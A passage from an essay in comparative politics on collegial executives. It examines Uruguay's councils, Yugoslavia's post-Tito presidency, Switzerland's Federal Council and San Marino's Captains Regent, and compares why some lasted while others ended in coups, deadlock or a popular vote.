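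Geddes and her colleagues score a country only while it is a dictatorship, so their scores do not cover elected councils such as Switzerland's. A country that elects a strong leader enters the data only if he later restricts competition, which leaves out leaders whom courts or voters stopped in time. Several of the indicators would also make little sense for a democracy. For example, an elected premier rarely needs a private army to take over the work of his cabinet.

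Kuehn, Llanos and Richter (2026) argue that individual executives are gradually accumulating authority in all types of regime, including democracies, and that fixed labels such as "personalist" hide the change. But the juntas lacked the main protections that elected colleagues can have. In Libya, Argentina and Chile, the members of the executive had closed the legislature or ruled without one, and they had little to fear from judges until Chile's constitutional court began work. The failure rate of coups is therefore weak evidence about a council whose members can appeal to voters.

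## Councils that divided power between parties or peoples: Uruguay and Yugoslavia

Voters or parliaments chose most members of Uruguay's and Yugoslavia's councils, whereas juntas had excluded both. Uruguay divided its executive between two parties from 1919 to 1933 and again from 1952 to 1967. Yugoslavia divided its collective presidency among its republics and provinces. The presidency took over when Josip Broz Tito died in 1980 and broke down in 1991.

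### A president beside a council

José Batlle y Ordóñez wanted a council to replace Uruguay's president, but the compromise constitution that took effect in 1919 created a council and kept the president.

The president served four years. He commanded the army, kept order, conducted foreign policy and appointed the ministers of defence, the interior and foreign affairs. A National Council of Administration ran the rest of the government, including education, public works and industry. Every two years voters chose three of its nine members for six-year terms. The winning party took two of the three seats and the runner-up took one, so the losing side was always represented. The council decided ordinary business by majority.

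The president and the council still depended on each other. Chasquetti explains that the president chose police chiefs from lists that the council drew up. The president could also object to the council's bills on the budget, taxes and foreign trade, and the council then needed the votes of two-thirds of its members to insist on them.

The arrangement suited the National Party, which had last fought a civil war against Batlle's Colorado Party in 1904, because the party could now influence policy and senior appointments without winning the presidency. But both parties were coalitions of rival factions, and the council included former presidents, among them Batlle. The members' quarrels entertained the public and had little to do with the council's routine business. The council had more influence in the mid-1920s, when the presidents were moderates from small factions.

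Gabriel Terra, whom voters elected president in 1930, came from Batlle's faction but soon broke with most of it. The Depression had begun, and the two halves of the executive were blocking each other. Batlle's followers, who held six of the nine council seats by 1932, wanted to abolish the presidency, while Terra and most of the National Party wanted to abolish the council. Neither side could lawfully make its change, because a constitutional amendment needed two-thirds of both chambers in two successive legislatures. Terra proposed a referendum, but his opponents in parliament blocked it. He then imposed emergency security measures, which parliament rejected. On 31 March 1933 he dissolved parliament and the council.

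Terra's usurpation grew out of a deadlock, but it came from outside the council. He was president, a separate office to which the constitution had given control of the army and the police. The council controlled most of the ministries but had nobody to defend it. Terra also had political allies, including Luis Alberto de Herrera, who led the largest faction of the National Party. The constitution of 1934 rewarded them by dividing the Senate equally between the leading lists of the two largest parties, while the coup's opponents boycotted the elections.

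The design made the coup easier, but it can hardly be the whole explanation, because soldiers had overthrown presidents who held executive power alone in Argentina and Brazil in 1930, during the same economic crisis.

### Six seats for the winners and three for the losers

Uruguay returned to a single president, but by 1951 several groups had reasons to want a council again. Batlle's heirs wanted to carry out his original plan, and some also wanted to stop his nephew, Luis Batlle Berres, from winning a second presidency. Herrera had fought against councils for decades, but his party kept losing presidential elections, and he saw a council as a way to gain a share of power. Voters narrowly approved the change in December 1951, on a very low turnout.

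| | National Council of Administration, 1919–1933 | National Council of Government, 1952–1967 |
|---|---|---|
| Executive | Nine councillors and a president | Nine councillors |
| Seats | Of every three elected, two for the winning party | Six for the winning party, three for the runner-up |
| Term | Six years, a third replaced every two years | Four years, all replaced together |
| Army and police | Under the president | Under the council |
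| How it ended | The president's coup | A popular vote |

The new council appointed and dismissed ministers. It decided by simple majority, which meant five votes if all nine members were present. From 1955 the chair rotated every year among the councillors of the winning party.

With six seats, the winning party could in principle outvote the opposition on everything. It did so easily from 1955 to 1959, when one Colorado faction held all six. The National Party won the next two elections, but its factions split the six seats three and three in the first of these councils and four and two in the second. No faction had the five votes needed to decide alone, so every controversial measure required a bargain.

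The council governed at an unlucky time, when the economy had stagnated and inflation had become chronic. Chasquetti quotes the historian Benjamín Nahum, who thought that exchange rates and financial policy called for fast or confidential decisions, which the council could seldom make because it had to consult several factions. Its decisions often came too late. Hamilton made a similar complaint about plural executives. But the factions also divided parliament, which repeatedly questioned ministers, so a single president would have faced much of the same resistance.

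In 1958 and 1962, voters rejected proposals to restore the presidency. By 1966 nearly every faction of both parties supported the change, and voters approved it. The council had lasted fifteen years, and no member had tried to take it over. The new constitution gave the president more power than his predecessors had in the 1940s. He could, for example, send parliament urgent bills that became law if it failed to act in time.

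In June 1973 President Juan María Bordaberry dissolved parliament with the support of the armed forces, and Uruguay remained a dictatorship until 1985. President Alfredo Baldomir had carried out a milder coup in 1942 to change the 1934 constitution. In all three of Uruguay's twentieth-century coups, the president broke the constitution. This fits Batlle's warning about presidents, although the officers behind Bordaberry might have overthrown a council too.

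### A fictional Uruguay

Many historians have argued that collegial executives cannot act decisively and damage democracy. Altman tested the second claim on Uruguay, which he considers the only robust democracy to have switched twice between single and collegial executives. He used the synthetic control method, combining data from other countries to model a Uruguay that had kept a single president.

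Altman found that the councils had no effect on Uruguay's level of democracy. This is good evidence against the claim that collegial executives always harm democracy, because one clear exception refutes it, but much weaker evidence that they are generally safe. Researchers usually judge a result from a single country by repeating the calculation for countries that never changed their executive and checking how much each differs from its fictional version. If those differences are often large, the method would miss a small or moderate effect in Uruguay.

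The finding also has no bearing on the first claim, because a fully democratic council can still decide too slowly about the currency. The earlier Uruguayan design was only half collegial, so it provides evidence about a council governing alongside a president.

Uruguay was also an unusual place to try collegial government. Ortega (2019), in *El Consejo Nacional de Administración de la República Oriental del Uruguay (1919-1933)*, links it to a political culture that he considers more advanced than its neighbours'. According to Altman's *Collegiate Executives and Direct Democracy in Switzerland and Uruguay* (2008), Uruguay copied the Swiss model but got quite different results because its politicians used similar institutions for opposite purposes. Altman concludes that a country cannot simply import an institution and expect it to work as it did where it originated.

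### Yugoslavia's presidency after Tito

Uruguay's parties disagreed about who should run the country, but neither wanted to leave it. Yugoslavia's council had to hold together republics that might.

Tito had led Yugoslavia since the Second World War. In 1970 he said that a collective presidency would prevent a crisis over who should replace him, though some insiders suspected that he wanted to block a particular rival. The first version, in 1971, had 23 members and proved unwieldy. According to *Od mira do rata*, a collection of the presidency's documents (Nikolić and Petrović 2011), the constitution of 1974 gave one seat to each of the six republics: Slovenia, Croatia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Serbia, Montenegro and Macedonia. Vojvodina and Kosovo, two self-governing provinces inside Serbia, also had one seat each. The head of the ruling party, the League of Communists, held a ninth seat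 until 1988.

Each republic or province chose its own member for five years. The presidency was head of state and supreme commander of the Yugoslav People's Army, while a prime minister and cabinet handled daily government. The position of chair passed every year to the member from a different republic or province. The chair could call and run meetings but had no extra power over decisions. The rotation kept anyone from becoming as dominant as Tito had been, but it also meant that most citizens did not know who their head of state was.

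The members were supposed to reach agreement, but a majority could decide most questions, which after 1988 meant five of the eight votes. Some matters, many of them concerning defence and emergencies, required two-thirds, or six votes. Before 1989 the members seldom outvoted one another. They were senior communists, many of whom had known each other for decades, and the party settled most disagreements before they met. In 1981 they agreed without much difficulty to use force against protests in Kosovo.

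That changed as the older generation died or retired. The League of Communists stopped functioning in January 1990, and by the end of the year every republic had held multiparty elections. The new members included Janez Drnovšek of Slovenia and Stjepan Mesić of Croatia, who openly defended the interests of their own republics. The voting rules stayed the same, but no party now had the authority to make the members compromise.

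### How Serbia came to control four votes

Slobodan Milošević took control of Serbia's Communist party in 1987. Mass rallies of his supporters forced out the leaders of Vojvodina in October 1988 and those of Montenegro in January 1989. In March 1989 Serbia changed its constitution to take away most of the self-government of Vojvodina and Kosovo, and in 1990 it dissolved Kosovo's assembly.

The two provinces nevertheless kept their seats in the federal presidency, so Serbia could usually count on four votes: its own, Montenegro's and the two provinces'. The equal seats were meant to prevent any republic from dominating the others, but this depended on each republic or province choosing its member independently. Milošević was not a member of the presidency, but he gained influence over it by controlling the bodies that filled its seats.

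Riza Sapunxhiu, Kosovo's member, was an uneasy part of this bloc. Mesić once asked him how he could vote for Serbia's proposals when they were so plainly against the interests of Kosovo's people. Sapunxhiu answered that he could achieve a little where he was, but would not last until the next meeting if he ever voted against Serbia.

### The vote on emergency measures

By early 1991, Serbia and Montenegro wanted to keep the federation, Slovenia and Croatia wanted a loose confederation, and Bosnia and Macedonia wanted a common state with fewer powers (Jovanović 2025, *Martovske demonstracije srpske opozicije u jeku jugoslovenske krize 1991. godine*). Slovenia and Croatia were also building up their own armed forces. In January the presidency ordered all illegal armed groups to disband, but Croatia did not comply.

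On 9 March opponents of Milošević filled the centre of Belgrade. The presidency's office telephoned Drnovšek, who was near Ljubljana, to ask for his vote on sending in the army. He and Mesić refused to approve it, but most of the other members agreed, and tanks moved into Belgrade that evening.

Three days later Borisav Jović, Serbia's member and that year's chairman, called the presidency to a meeting with the generals. A bus took the members to an unheated army command post, where a camera was filming. General Veljko Kadijević, the defence secretary, asked them to declare a state of emergency across Yugoslavia, suspend laws that contradicted the federal constitution and mobilise part of the army. He also proposed new elections and a new constitution within six months.

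Accounts of the vote on 12 March conflict. Vasil Tupurkovski, Macedonia's member, remembered four votes in favour, including Sapunxhiu's, and Jović shouting at Bogić Bogićević of Bosnia to give him the fifth. In excerpts printed by Drnovšek, in *March Sessions of the Presidency in the JNA HQ*, Sapunxhiu prefers a warning to emergency measures. Nikolić and Petrović reconstructed the meeting from memoirs and a television film because the full transcript was not available. They also point out that the rules required a two-thirds majority for temporary emergency measures, in which case even Bogićević's vote would not have been enough.

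The presidency met again on 14 and 15 March, and this time the members rejected a slightly altered proposal by five votes to three. Bogićević, a Bosnian Serb, voted against it despite threats against his family. Sapunxhiu, whose two sons were serving in the army, also voted against it.

Jović resigned that evening, and the members from Montenegro and Vojvodina joined him. Drnovšek, a political opponent, suspected a plan to leave the army without a commander so that it could act alone. Jović's diary partly supports this suspicion. In it he wrote that on 13 March Kadijević had told him and Milošević that the army was going to stage a coup. Kadijević wrote that Milošević had first suggested a military takeover, but that he himself had refused. Kadijević had also flown secretly to Moscow to ask for Soviet protection against Western intervention, but had come back without it.

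The army did not move. The five remaining members met under Mesić on 16 March to show that the presidency still existed. The following week Serbia's parliament voted overwhelmingly to reject Jović's resignation, according to Deseret News' *Serbian assembly rejects resignation*. Parliament also dismissed Sapunxhiu, as he had predicted, and replaced him with Sejdo Bajramović, who voted with Serbia. The presidency was now split four against four.

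### The blocked rotation

On 15 May 1991 the chair was due to pass from Jović to Mesić. The members had to confirm the change by a vote, which had always been a formality.

| Seat | Emergency measures, 15 March | Mesić as president, 15 May |
|---|---|---|
| Slovenia, Croatia, Bosnia, Macedonia | Against | For |
| Serbia, Vojvodina | For | Against |
| Kosovo | Against (Sapunxhiu) | Against (Bajramović) |
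| Montenegro | For | Abstained |

Mesić got four of the five votes he needed. The Los Angeles Times' *Yugoslavia Leadership Falls Apart* (1991) reported that Montenegro's temporary delegate would not vote because the federal parliament had not yet confirmed the republic's new member. Parliament confirmed the member the next day, but a second meeting on 17 May also failed, and Mesić walked out with the members from Slovenia and Macedonia. This left the country without a head of state or a lawful commander for the army.

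If the chair had passed automatically, four members could not have stopped Mesić from taking it. He would still have faced a divided presidency in which his vote counted no more than any other member's. On 25 June Slovenia and Croatia declared independence, and within days the army was fighting in Slovenia. European mediators then persuaded Serbia's bloc to accept Mesić, but he never gained control of the army.

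### Did the deadlock break up the country?

Šturanović (2024), in *Federalizam po Ustavu SFRJ iz 1974. godine*, blames the constitution, arguing that its requirement of consensus on constitutional questions gave every republic and province a veto, which blocked decisions. The events of May support part of this argument. The presidency was one of the last places where the republics negotiated, and when it stopped working, their leaders had less reason to wait.

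Slovenia and Croatia had already begun to leave Yugoslavia before the presidency voted on using force in March 1991. Slovenes had voted for independence in December 1990, and Croatia's parliament had approved a procedure for leaving in February 1991. In the March vote, a majority of the presidency refused to authorise force. This was a decision, but Jović called it paralysis because he had lost. If he had won, the army would have had legal authority to disarm Slovenia's territorial forces. Drnovšek told the meeting that this would lead to fighting in Slovenia, and he was probably right, so the failed vote may have delayed the war by a few months.

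The presidency's decisions often had little effect. At the March meeting General Blagoje Adžić, the chief of staff, complained that nobody obeyed the presidency's orders any more. Drnovšek said the same week that the presidency had adopted many of the army's proposals, so the problem lay elsewhere. On 12 March Mesić asked whether he was under arrest. Kadijević later wrote that the army would not have started any arrests with members of the presidency, because they had hardly any power.

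Power had moved to the leaders of the republics and to the generals. The historian Marko Attila Hoare writes that Serbia's leaders adopted a plan to expel Slovenia and part of Croatia from the federation, while Kadijević would have preferred a coup that restored a centralised Yugoslavia. Peščanik's *The break up of Yugoslavia part II* quotes Jović's diary, in which Milošević discusses which generals to dismiss. As president of Serbia, Milošević had no constitutional authority over the army, but Kadijević accepted his influence.

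The deadlock therefore hastened the break-up but was mostly a result of it. A different voting rule could not have satisfied both Milošević, who insisted that all Serbs should live in one state, and the governments of Slovenia and Croatia. In October 1991 the members from Serbia, Montenegro, Vojvodina and Kosovo began meeting without the others. Serbian Digest's *The Chronology of Disintegration* records that they proclaimed themselves an incomplete presidency and declared an immediate danger of war. These four could agree, which ended the deadlock, but Slovenia and Croatia did not come back.

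## Switzerland's Federal Council and San Marino's Captains Regent

A seven-member Federal Council has governed Switzerland since November 1848. It was created by a new constitution after a short civil war between the cantons, the country's member states. No councillor has ever taken power from the other six. Uruguay twice borrowed from the Swiss model, but neither version lasted. San Marino, a tiny republic surrounded by Italy, has had two Captains Regent at a time since at least 1243.

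The Swiss took the idea of collegial government partly from the French Revolution. According to Swissinfo's *The strengths of a ‘weak’ Swiss government*, France soon abandoned the idea, but it suited Switzerland, which was made up of many small political communities.

### Seven ministers and no prime minister

After each general election, the 246 members of the two chambers of the Swiss parliament meet together and fill the Federal Council's seven seats one at a time by secret ballot, starting with the seat of the longest-serving councillor. Because all seven votes take place on the same day, a party that helps unseat another party's councillor can expect retaliation when its own councillor's seat comes up.

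A Swiss federal councillor serves a four-year term, and parliament cannot remove them before it ends. Re-election is almost automatic. Linder and Mueller (2021) record in *Consensus Democracy* that even the least popular of the seven kept his seat in December 2019, with 145 votes. Only 121 people had served on the council by 2023, and councillors have stayed in office for over ten years on average.

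Each member of Switzerland's Federal Council runs one department, such as finance or defence, but the council makes important decisions together. The Swiss Confederation's *Government and Administration Organisation Act* (1997) requires at least four members to be present and a majority of at least three votes. All seven members must then defend the decision. Swissinfo's *‘One for all, all for one’* gives the example of Albert Rösti, the environment minister, who had ties to the oil industry before he took office. In 2023 he campaigned for a climate law that his party, the right-wing Swiss People's Party, opposed. The council meets in secret, and its minutes normally stay closed for thirty years.

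Every year parliament elects one of the seven councillors as president, who cannot serve two years running. The president's vote counts double in a tie, which can happen only when fewer than seven vote. In an emergency, the president can also act alone if the council cannot meet, but must ask the others to approve the decision afterwards. The Swiss government's *Governing is the Federal Council's main task* therefore goes slightly too far in describing the president as having no special rights.

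Adrian Vatter, a political scientist at the University of Bern, says in uniAKTUELL's *The Federal Council* (2025) that the members decide by building consensus and not by majority vote. He is describing a habit, since the law provides for majority votes. The possibility of a vote encourages consensus, because a member who knows that the others can outvote him has a good reason to compromise.

### The party formula

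For more than forty years the Radicals, the liberal party that had led the winning side in the civil war, held all seven seats. From 1874 their opponents could force a popular vote on new federal laws. The Catholic Conservatives had little hope of winning a majority in parliament, but they used these votes to defeat one Radical project after another. In 1891 the Radicals gave them a seat on the council. Linder and Mueller point out that this friendly gesture was coerced, since the Radicals' majority was becoming useless.

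Other parties joined the Federal Council for similar reasons. The farmers' party won a seat around 1930. The Social Democrats became the largest party in the lower house in 1935, but the other parties kept them off the council until 1943, when the war made unity seem urgent. In 1959 the four parties agreed on what the Swiss call the magic formula.

| Year of change | Radicals | Catholic Conservatives, now the Centre | Social Democrats | Farmers' party, now the People's Party |
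|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1848 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1891 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1959 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 2003 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2008 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1, plus 1 for a breakaway party |
| 2015 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The formula is an informal agreement that does not legally bind parliament, but it makes the council harder to capture. A majority needs four votes and no party has more than two seats, so anyone relying on party loyalty would have to control at least two rival parties. But the council had already lasted 43 years under a single party without a usurpation, so the formula cannot explain its early survival.

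### Parliament, voters and a part-time army

The Swiss constitution makes parliament the supreme authority, subject to the rights of the people and the cantons. Parliament approves the budget and supervises the Federal Council. It cannot force the council to resign, so members of parliament can vote against a government bill without causing a crisis.

The 26 cantons, which have their own governments, taxes and police, also limit the council's power. Any 50,000 citizens can force a popular vote on a new law if they sign a request within 100 days, and 100,000 can propose a constitutional amendment, which needs a majority of both voters and cantons to pass. Linder and Mueller report that opponents challenge fewer than 7 per cent of laws by forcing a vote. The threat of a vote still shapes nearly all laws, because the government consults parties, cantons and interest groups in advance to find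 out who might collect signatures.

The courts are a weaker check. Nobody can challenge an act of the council or of parliament in the Federal Supreme Court unless a law makes an exception, so restraining the executive is mostly up to politicians and voters.

A Swiss federal councillor plotting against the others would have no standing force to command. The army is a militia, in which most soldiers are civilians who train for a few weeks at a time. It has no general in peacetime; parliament elects one when war threatens, and last did so in 1939. The council can mobilise troops in an emergency, but it must summon parliament at once if it calls up more than 4,000 or expects to need the troops for over three weeks.

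The general parliament elected in 1914, Ulrich Wille, strongly favoured Germany. According to *Domestic Politics and Neutrality (Switzerland)* (Moos, 2017), he considered joining the war on Germany's side in the summer of 1915. When two Swiss colonels passed staff documents to Germany and its allies, he called it mere tactlessness. Yet Switzerland stayed neutral. Wille would have needed the council and parliament to agree to a war, and many of his soldiers came from French-speaking cantons that sympathised with France.

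### Arthur Hoffmann's telegrams

The foreign minister, Arthur Hoffmann, committed the worst known breach of collegiality. In May 1917 Robert Grimm, a Social Democratic member of parliament, went to Petrograd to explore the chances of peace. The tsar had fallen two months earlier, and Russia was still at war with Germany. Hoffmann sent Grimm Germany's peace terms in the official Swiss cipher. The Russian foreign ministry deciphered the telegram, and somebody leaked it.

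France and Britain took the affair as an attempt to help Germany make a separate peace in the east. Hoffmann resigned on 18 June, according to Dodis, a database of Swiss diplomatic documents. The Spectator reported that parliament heard his letter the next day, and a council statement that it had known nothing of what he was doing. This may well be true, though his colleagues would have had good reason to say it even if it were false.

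Nobody had the legal power to dismiss Hoffmann, but he resigned within days of the Russian discovery. Foreign governments and the French-speaking Swiss were furious, and his colleagues could not defend him without endangering the country's neutrality. They needed a foreign minister whom both groups would trust, and parliament elected Gustave Ador of Geneva, the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross.

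The council got rid of a member who had broken its rules, but it had not discovered the breach itself. Because he ran a department, he could use the state's cipher to conduct a private foreign policy. If the Russians had not read his telegrams, his colleagues might have learned of the plan only when it succeeded.

### Full powers in two world wars

In August 1914 parliament gave the council unlimited powers to protect the country's security, neutrality and economic supplies. *Vollmachtenregime* (Schneider 2015) counts more than 1,000 emergency decrees, some of which censored the press or overrode the cantons. In early 1916 the governments of Vaud and Geneva protested against a "dictatorial regime". The council promised to report regularly to parliament but kept its powers until late 1921, three years after the war ended.

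Parliament granted the council full powers again in August 1939. Between then and 1945, the council issued about 1,800 emergency ordinances, while parliament passed only 220 laws and ordinances. The council was again slow to give the powers up. The legal historian Kley (2015) writes in *Mit Macht durch den Krieg* that the council believed it could never again govern without them.

The emergency regime had taken away citizens' power to reject laws, but they could still propose constitutional amendments. In 1946 campaigners submitted two proposals to restore direct democracy. The government delayed a vote on the first for three years, and the proposal passed by a slim margin in 1949. The campaigners withdrew the second in return for an end to the emergency regime in 1952. Swissinfo's *How Swiss direct democracy made a comeback after authoritarian rule* (2019) reports that Marcel Regamey, one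 of the men behind the successful proposal, loathed democracy and mainly wanted to keep the central government out of his canton's affairs.

These years are the most serious evidence against the Swiss council. Hamilton had warned that the members of a small board could unite to abuse their power, and collegiality did not protect against that. It may have stopped any one councillor from keeping the emergency powers for himself, but it did not make the seven more willing to return them.

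The rules are stricter now. Under the 1949 amendment, an urgent law that bypasses the voters expires after a year unless they approve it. An emergency ordinance that the council issues to protect security lapses unless the council sends parliament a bill within six months.

### How Christoph Blocher lost his seat

Parliament has refused to re-elect a sitting councillor only four times, most recently in 2007. Christoph Blocher, the dominant figure in the People's Party, had entered the council four years earlier by taking the seat of a Christian Democrat, Ruth Metzler. His opponents accused him of continuing to campaign for his party against the council's positions. In October 2007 the People's Party won 29 per cent of the vote, more than any other party. That December parliament replaced him with Eveline Widmer-Schlumpf, a more moderate member of the same party, by 125 votes to 115.

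Blocher's defeat is the clearest case of an outside enforcer removing a powerful member. He was a popular party leader, yet he lost his office in a morning, and the government still worked the next day. But parliament had to wait until the end of his term, and the secret ballot required no charge or proof. Many of those who voted against him disliked his policies, so the vote is better evidence that parliament can remove a councillor than that it can recognise a dangerous one.

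The People's Party then went into opposition for a year and drove out Widmer-Schlumpf's supporters, who founded their own party. To prevent a repeat, it also adopted a rule that any member who accepts a seat on the council without the party's nomination loses party membership. Gut (2026) argues in *Bundesratswahl und „Zauberformel“* that if the rule deters every suitable candidate, it greatly reduces parliament's freedom to choose.

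The rule matters now because Guy Parmelin, a People's Party councillor and this year's president, is leaving on 31 December 2026. Parliament will elect his successor on 9 December, according to Swissinfo's *Candidates line up to replace Swiss government minister Parmelin* (2026). If party leaders effectively choose the councillors and parliament only confirms them, the councillors will owe their seats to the leaders.

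### Credit Suisse and the American tariffs

In March 2023 customers were pulling their money out of Credit Suisse, Switzerland's second-largest bank. Over one weekend the Federal Council arranged for UBS, a bigger rival, to buy the bank for three billion francs. The council used emergency powers to let the banks merge without a shareholder vote, and the state promised guarantees of 109 billion francs. A delegation of six members of parliament approved the guarantees. The lower house voted against them the following month, but the state was already committed.

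Parliament then set up a rare commission of inquiry, which reported in December 2024. It blamed the bank's managers above all and criticised the financial regulator for relaxing the rules for Credit Suisse. It also found that Ueli Maurer, the finance minister until the end of 2022, had told his colleagues too little about the bank's troubles, apparently because he feared leaks.

Seven equals can decide quickly, contrary to what Weber and Hamilton would have expected. But they did so by bypassing the usual checks. The council has used its emergency powers fairly often since it first applied the current version to rescue UBS in 2008, including 18 times in 2020, during the pandemic. Maurer's silence resembles Hoffmann's in that both men controlled information the others needed, and a council cannot correct a colleague's mistake if it does not hear about the problem.

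The tariff dispute tested leadership abroad. In the summer of 2025 Swiss officials thought they had reached an understanding with the United States, and the council approved it. On 31 July Karin Keller-Sutter, the finance minister and that year's president, called President Donald Trump. The call went badly, and Trump imposed a 39 per cent tariff on Swiss goods, compared with 15 per cent for the European Union. Keller-Sutter and Parmelin flew to Washington a few days later and came home without a deal. In November, after a group of Swiss business leaders had visited Trump, the two governments agreed on 15 per cent.

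Critics thought Switzerland had no leader who could bargain. A one-year president has little time to build a relationship with a foreign leader and cannot offer large concessions without asking six colleagues. But Trump was objecting to the Swiss trade surplus, which would have existed under a prime minister too. The European Union also had far more trade to bargain with, so the difference between the two tariffs is weak evidence about the structure of the Swiss government.

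### Slow, leaderless and split into departments?

Swiss critics have called for a larger council and a stronger president since the nineteenth century. One complaint is that voters cannot tell whom to hold accountable when everybody decides, which the political analyst Michael Hermann calls a "responsibility deficit". Kaspar Villiger, a councillor from 1989 to 2003, replies that uncontrolled executive power makes disasters more likely, and that ministers with secure jobs can risk being unpopular when the country needs it. His point about secure jobs is hard to dismiss, but the same security also protects ministers who are bad at the work.

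Critics also complain of weak planning. Sustainable Governance Indicators' *Executive Capacity*, part of an international comparison, describes Swiss strategic planning as underdeveloped. It attributes this to collegial government, federalism and the uncertainty of popular votes, among other causes. Much of the slowness also comes from outside the council. In 1957 the council proposed letting women vote in federal elections, but male voters rejected the change in 1959 and accepted it only in 1971.

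Pascal Sciarini, a political scientist in Geneva, is more worried about "departmentalisation". With only seven departments, each minister is so busy that he or she has little time for the others' work. This makes the council less unified and increases the risk that a minister will act alone. Sciarini also thinks the council has failed to lead on relations with the European Union. He wants all seven ministers to agree on a clear public position and then promote it, which he considers quite compatible with collegiality.

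A larger council would reduce each member's workload but make agreement harder. A 2019 proposal for nine councillors passed the lower house and failed in the upper one. Vatter opposes a larger council because he thinks a group without a leader stops working beyond a certain size. After talking to about twenty former councillors, he suggests a separate presidential department to improve coordination, as some cantons and cities have. This might help, but a permanent department would also give a president staff and influence that the annual rotation has so far prevented anyone from accumulating.

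Voters have been even more cautious than parliament. They rejected all three popular initiatives to reform the council, launched in 1899, 1939 and 2011, which proposed electing its members directly. They may be less satisfied now. A late 2024 poll reported in Swissinfo's *How have recent political and economic events influenced your trust* found for the first time that more people distrusted the government (47 per cent) than trusted it (42 per cent). The party formula is also under pressure. The Centre wants a second seat after the October 2027 elections, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss Centre Party eyes another seat in government as 2027 elections loom* (2026), and another party would have to give one up.

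### San Marino's six-month captains

The parliament of San Marino, a country of about 34,000 people, elects two Captains Regent every six months. They take office on 1 April and 1 October and usually come from different parties. Each can veto the other's acts, as a Roman consul could, and neither may hold the office again for three years. When they step down, citizens have a short period to complain about anything the captains did or failed to do, and a panel of constitutional judges reviews the complaints.

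San Marino has had paired captains regent for nearly eight centuries, but that whole period should not be counted as successful joint government. The captains once had considerable executive and judicial power and are now mainly heads of state. They preside over parliament and the cabinet without voting in either, and the cabinet runs the country. Because the two captains decide so little, the veto is unlikely to cause a deadlock.

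From 1923 until 1943 the local Fascist party ruled San Marino as a dictatorship, while new captains kept taking office every six months. Rotation and short terms stopped anyone from turning the captaincy into personal rule, but the party's leader, Giuliano Gozi, who was captain several times, could stay in power between terms because he was also foreign minister.

In 1957 the handover broke down. A left-wing coalition lost its majority just before parliament was due to elect new captains, and the outgoing pair declared parliament dissolved. The new majority set up a rival government in an unfinished factory near the border. Italy, more than a thousand times larger than San Marino, decided the outcome by recognising the rival government and sending police to surround the republic. The left-wing government gave way within about two weeks.

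### Does small size explain their survival?

Switzerland and San Marino are both small, which fits Weber's view that no great state could run a strong policy through a committee. But small size does not ensure that a collegial executive will last. Libya had only about two million people when Gaddafi began to push his colleagues aside, and Uruguay's first council fell to a coup. Small size is not necessary either, since Rome had two consuls for centuries while it conquered the Mediterranean.

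A better explanation may be that both countries have kept out of foreign wars. Switzerland has had no victorious general like Caesar or Bonaparte, whose soldiers had followed him for years and owed him their rewards. Because the country is neutral, the council also faces fewer urgent decisions about war and alliances, on which seven people from four parties might well disagree. Small countries have reason to stay neutral, but they can still be drawn into war, as Belgium was when Germany invaded it in 1914.

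Size probably matters more for San Marino. Its captains and citizens can know one another personally, and Italy would hardly tolerate a violent struggle for power inside its borders. Switzerland has some nine million people, four national languages and a history of religious civil war, so familiarity cannot explain much there. No large democracy has kept a Swiss-style council for long, so it is impossible to say how one would work in a country that expected to fight wars.

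## What the lasting executives had in common

The table compares eighteen collegial executives. It treats separate attempts in one country as separate cases.

| Executive | Members | Who chose them | Decision rule | Armed force | Outside enforcer | Duration and ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spartan kings | 2 | Birth, in two royal houses | None for disputes | Citizen army, under one king at a time from about 506 BC | Ephors | Several centuries; usurpation, 227–215 BC |
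| Roman consuls | 2 | Voters, every year | Mutual veto, separate commands | Citizen levies, later long-serving armies under proconsuls | Trial after leaving office | About three centuries from 367 BC; civil wars |
| Second Triumvirate | 3 | One another | Bargaining | Each had his own legions | None | Ten years on paper, perhaps one in practice; usurpation |
| Diocletian's four emperors | 4 | Diocletian | Deference to Diocletian | Each had his own army | None once Diocletian retired | 13 years; civil wars |
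| French Directory | 5 | The two Councils | Majority | Generals | The Councils, by a slow prosecution | 4 years; coup |
| Provisional consuls | 3 | Deputies left after the coup | Formal equality | Bonaparte | None | 5 weeks; new constitution favouring one consul |
| Soviet Politburo, 1922–30 | About 7 | Central Committee | Majority | Army and police under the party | Central Committee | 8 years; drift |
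| Soviet Presidium, 1953–58 | 11 in 1957 | Central Committee | Majority | Army and police under the party | Central Committee | 5 years; drift |
| Soviet Politburo, 1964–82 | Varied | Central Committee | Majority | Army and police chiefs, members from 1973 | Central Committee | 18 years; leader's death, after some drift |
| Chinese Standing Committee | Up to 9 | Outgoing leaders and elders | Equal votes | Chairman of the military commission | Party elders | About 20 years; drift after 2012 |
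| Libyan council | 12 | The officers who staged the coup | Unclear | One army, under Gaddafi | None | 6 years; usurpation |
| Argentine junta | 3 | The armed services | Bargaining, posts split in thirds | Each led one service | None | 7 years; lost war, then elections |
| Chilean junta | 4 | The armed services | Unanimity on laws | Each led one service | None at first | 16 years; lost popular vote |
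| Uruguay, 1919–33 | 9, beside a president | Voters | Majority | The president | Parliament | 14 years; president's coup |
| Uruguay, 1952–67 | 9 | Voters | Majority | The council | Parliament and voters | 15 years; popular vote |
| Yugoslav presidency | 8 or 9 | Republics and provinces | Majority or two-thirds | Federal army | Ruling party, until 1990 | 11 years after Tito; deadlock |
| Swiss Federal Council | 7 | Parliament | Majority, usually consensus | Militia | Parliament and voters | 178 years; continuing |
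| San Marino's captains | 2 | Parliament | Mutual veto | Very little | Judges, after each term | Since at least 1243, now mostly ceremonial; continuing |

Only the executives of Sparta, Rome, Switzerland and San Marino lasted more than a century. None of the others lasted much more than twenty years. In eleven of the eighteen cases, one person ended up with the power, sometimes after a civil war. Only Yugoslavia's presidency ended mainly in deadlock.

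### Who controlled the soldiers

For most of their history, no member of the long-lived executives commanded soldiers who depended on him for a living. Spartans and early Romans fought as citizens and went home afterwards, and most Swiss soldiers are civilians when not serving. Rome's consuls lost control of the state after landless veterans began to rely on their generals for farms.

The French Directory is the strongest counter-example to the idea that a collegial executive will last if its members do not command troops. Its constitution barred the directors from doing so, yet a general helped overthrow the Directory after four years. Uruguay's first council also had no troops, and the president was able to dissolve it because he did. Keeping members from commanding soldiers protects them from one another, but not from whoever does command the soldiers. Switzerland reduces this danger by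 having no general in peacetime.

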